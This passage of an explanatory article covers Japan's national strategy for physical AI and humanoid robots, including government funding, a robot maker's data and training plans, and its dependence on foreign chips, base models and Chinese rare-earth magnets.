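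The strategy covers 18 fields, among them manufacturing in small batches, warehousing, care and defence. It starts with eight kinds of task that need only simple judgement:

- inspection, indoors and outdoors
- transport, indoors and outdoors
- cleaning
- receiving, shipping and stacking goods on pallets
- handling
- welding, painting and machining

Work that needs dexterous fingers or closely combines walking with handling is left until about 2030 or later. Atom's first jobs therefore belong to the early group, although the legs and five-fingered hands that distinguish its robot are suited to the later work. A company that wants to move trays in 2027 with the government's help could choose a simpler machine.

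According to the accompanying policy package, the government will support investment in factories that mass-produce multi-purpose robots and important parts such as motors, reducers and sensors. It also plans to create steady public demand in disaster response, construction, research and defence. This could suit Atom, because legs are most useful in disaster areas and on building sites. However, Atom's GENIAC plan starts with logistics and then moves to manufacturing, and a robot for a muddy building site would need different feet, seals and training data.

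GENIAC helps pay for computing and for the robots that developers use to collect data. AIRoA is due to release a test version of its open robot model around June 2027. A public model could save Atom some basic training, but it would do the same for every competitor. The strategy also promotes development and adoption at the same time, instead of finishing the technology first as is usual, so that robots already in use supply data for building better ones.

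The draft national budget for fiscal 2026 allotted ¥387.3 billion to Japanese base models, data infrastructure and physical AI. Imaizumi puts the total investment planned for physical AI, one of the Takaichi government's strategic fields, at ¥10.5 trillion, and proposes spending all of it on Highlanders' method. That total probably combines public and private money, as the government's wider plan does. That plan aims for more than ¥370 trillion of investment in technology by 2040, according to AsiaOne's *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to use Nvidia technology* (2026). Private companies can cut their share if returns disappoint, so such totals are not guaranteed.

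Japan may have more trouble finding time than money. The Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, asks in *Japan's manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI* whether the country still has enough time. AIRoA's test model is due ten months after the Foundry opened, and Atom's complete model is due more than two years after that. Competitors are already collecting data from robots at work.

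### Japanese data and foreign chips

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in January that Japan would use decades of operating data from its factories and services to develop physical AI, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics. Much of that data describes machines and products, not the movements of a humanoid's hands, so it can't replace what Atom records in Toyosu. The factory and service data may still help a robot recognise parts or follow a production schedule. An economy ministry official said at the September panel that companies had become more willing to discuss access to their data over the past two years.

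Control over data reassures manufacturers about recordings of their production lines and lets Atom keep retraining its model even if an overseas supplier withdraws. Storing the recordings on its own computers also avoids a legal risk, because American law can require an American cloud company to hand over data it keeps in Japan. For some customers, control over the data is almost a requirement for buying. The AI company FastLabel, which is working with Kyushu Electric Power on inspection robots, calls in its GENIAC plan for hardware, data, computing and operations at power stations to be Japanese wherever possible.

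But data are of little use without chips to train on. Japan's established robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki joined Fujitsu in July in an initiative built on technology from the American company Nvidia, AsiaOne reported. If exports of new GPUs stopped, Atom could continue training at its present scale with the GPUs already in its cluster. Robot production would be more exposed to a halt in exports because each robot needs its own computer. A maker that relied on foreign processors would need at least 10,000 of them a year to build 10,000 robots.

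Building a VLA on a foreign base model, such as PaliGemma, creates a different sort of dependence, which keeping the robot recordings in Japan doesn't remove. The model's owner can't easily take back an open model that a developer has already downloaded, but it can refuse to release the next version or attach stricter terms to it. The developer also inherits any bias or hidden fault that comes from training data it has never seen.

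NEDO is funding a Japanese alternative partly for this reason. In the project's summary, Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology warn that Japan's specialised models are built on foreign base models, which adds to the country's deficit in digital trade. NEDO chose the two to build a model that will handle text, images, sound and eventually physical space, and they plan to release the trained weights in Japan before the project ends. Atom could build on that model if it is good enough, but if it falls well behind foreign ones, Atom will have to choose between using a Japanese model and having a robot that makes fewer mistakes.

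Parts can be just as hard to replace. Most compact robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. A humanoid with 50 of these motors needs magnets for all of them, even if a Japanese company makes the motors and the robot sends no recordings abroad.
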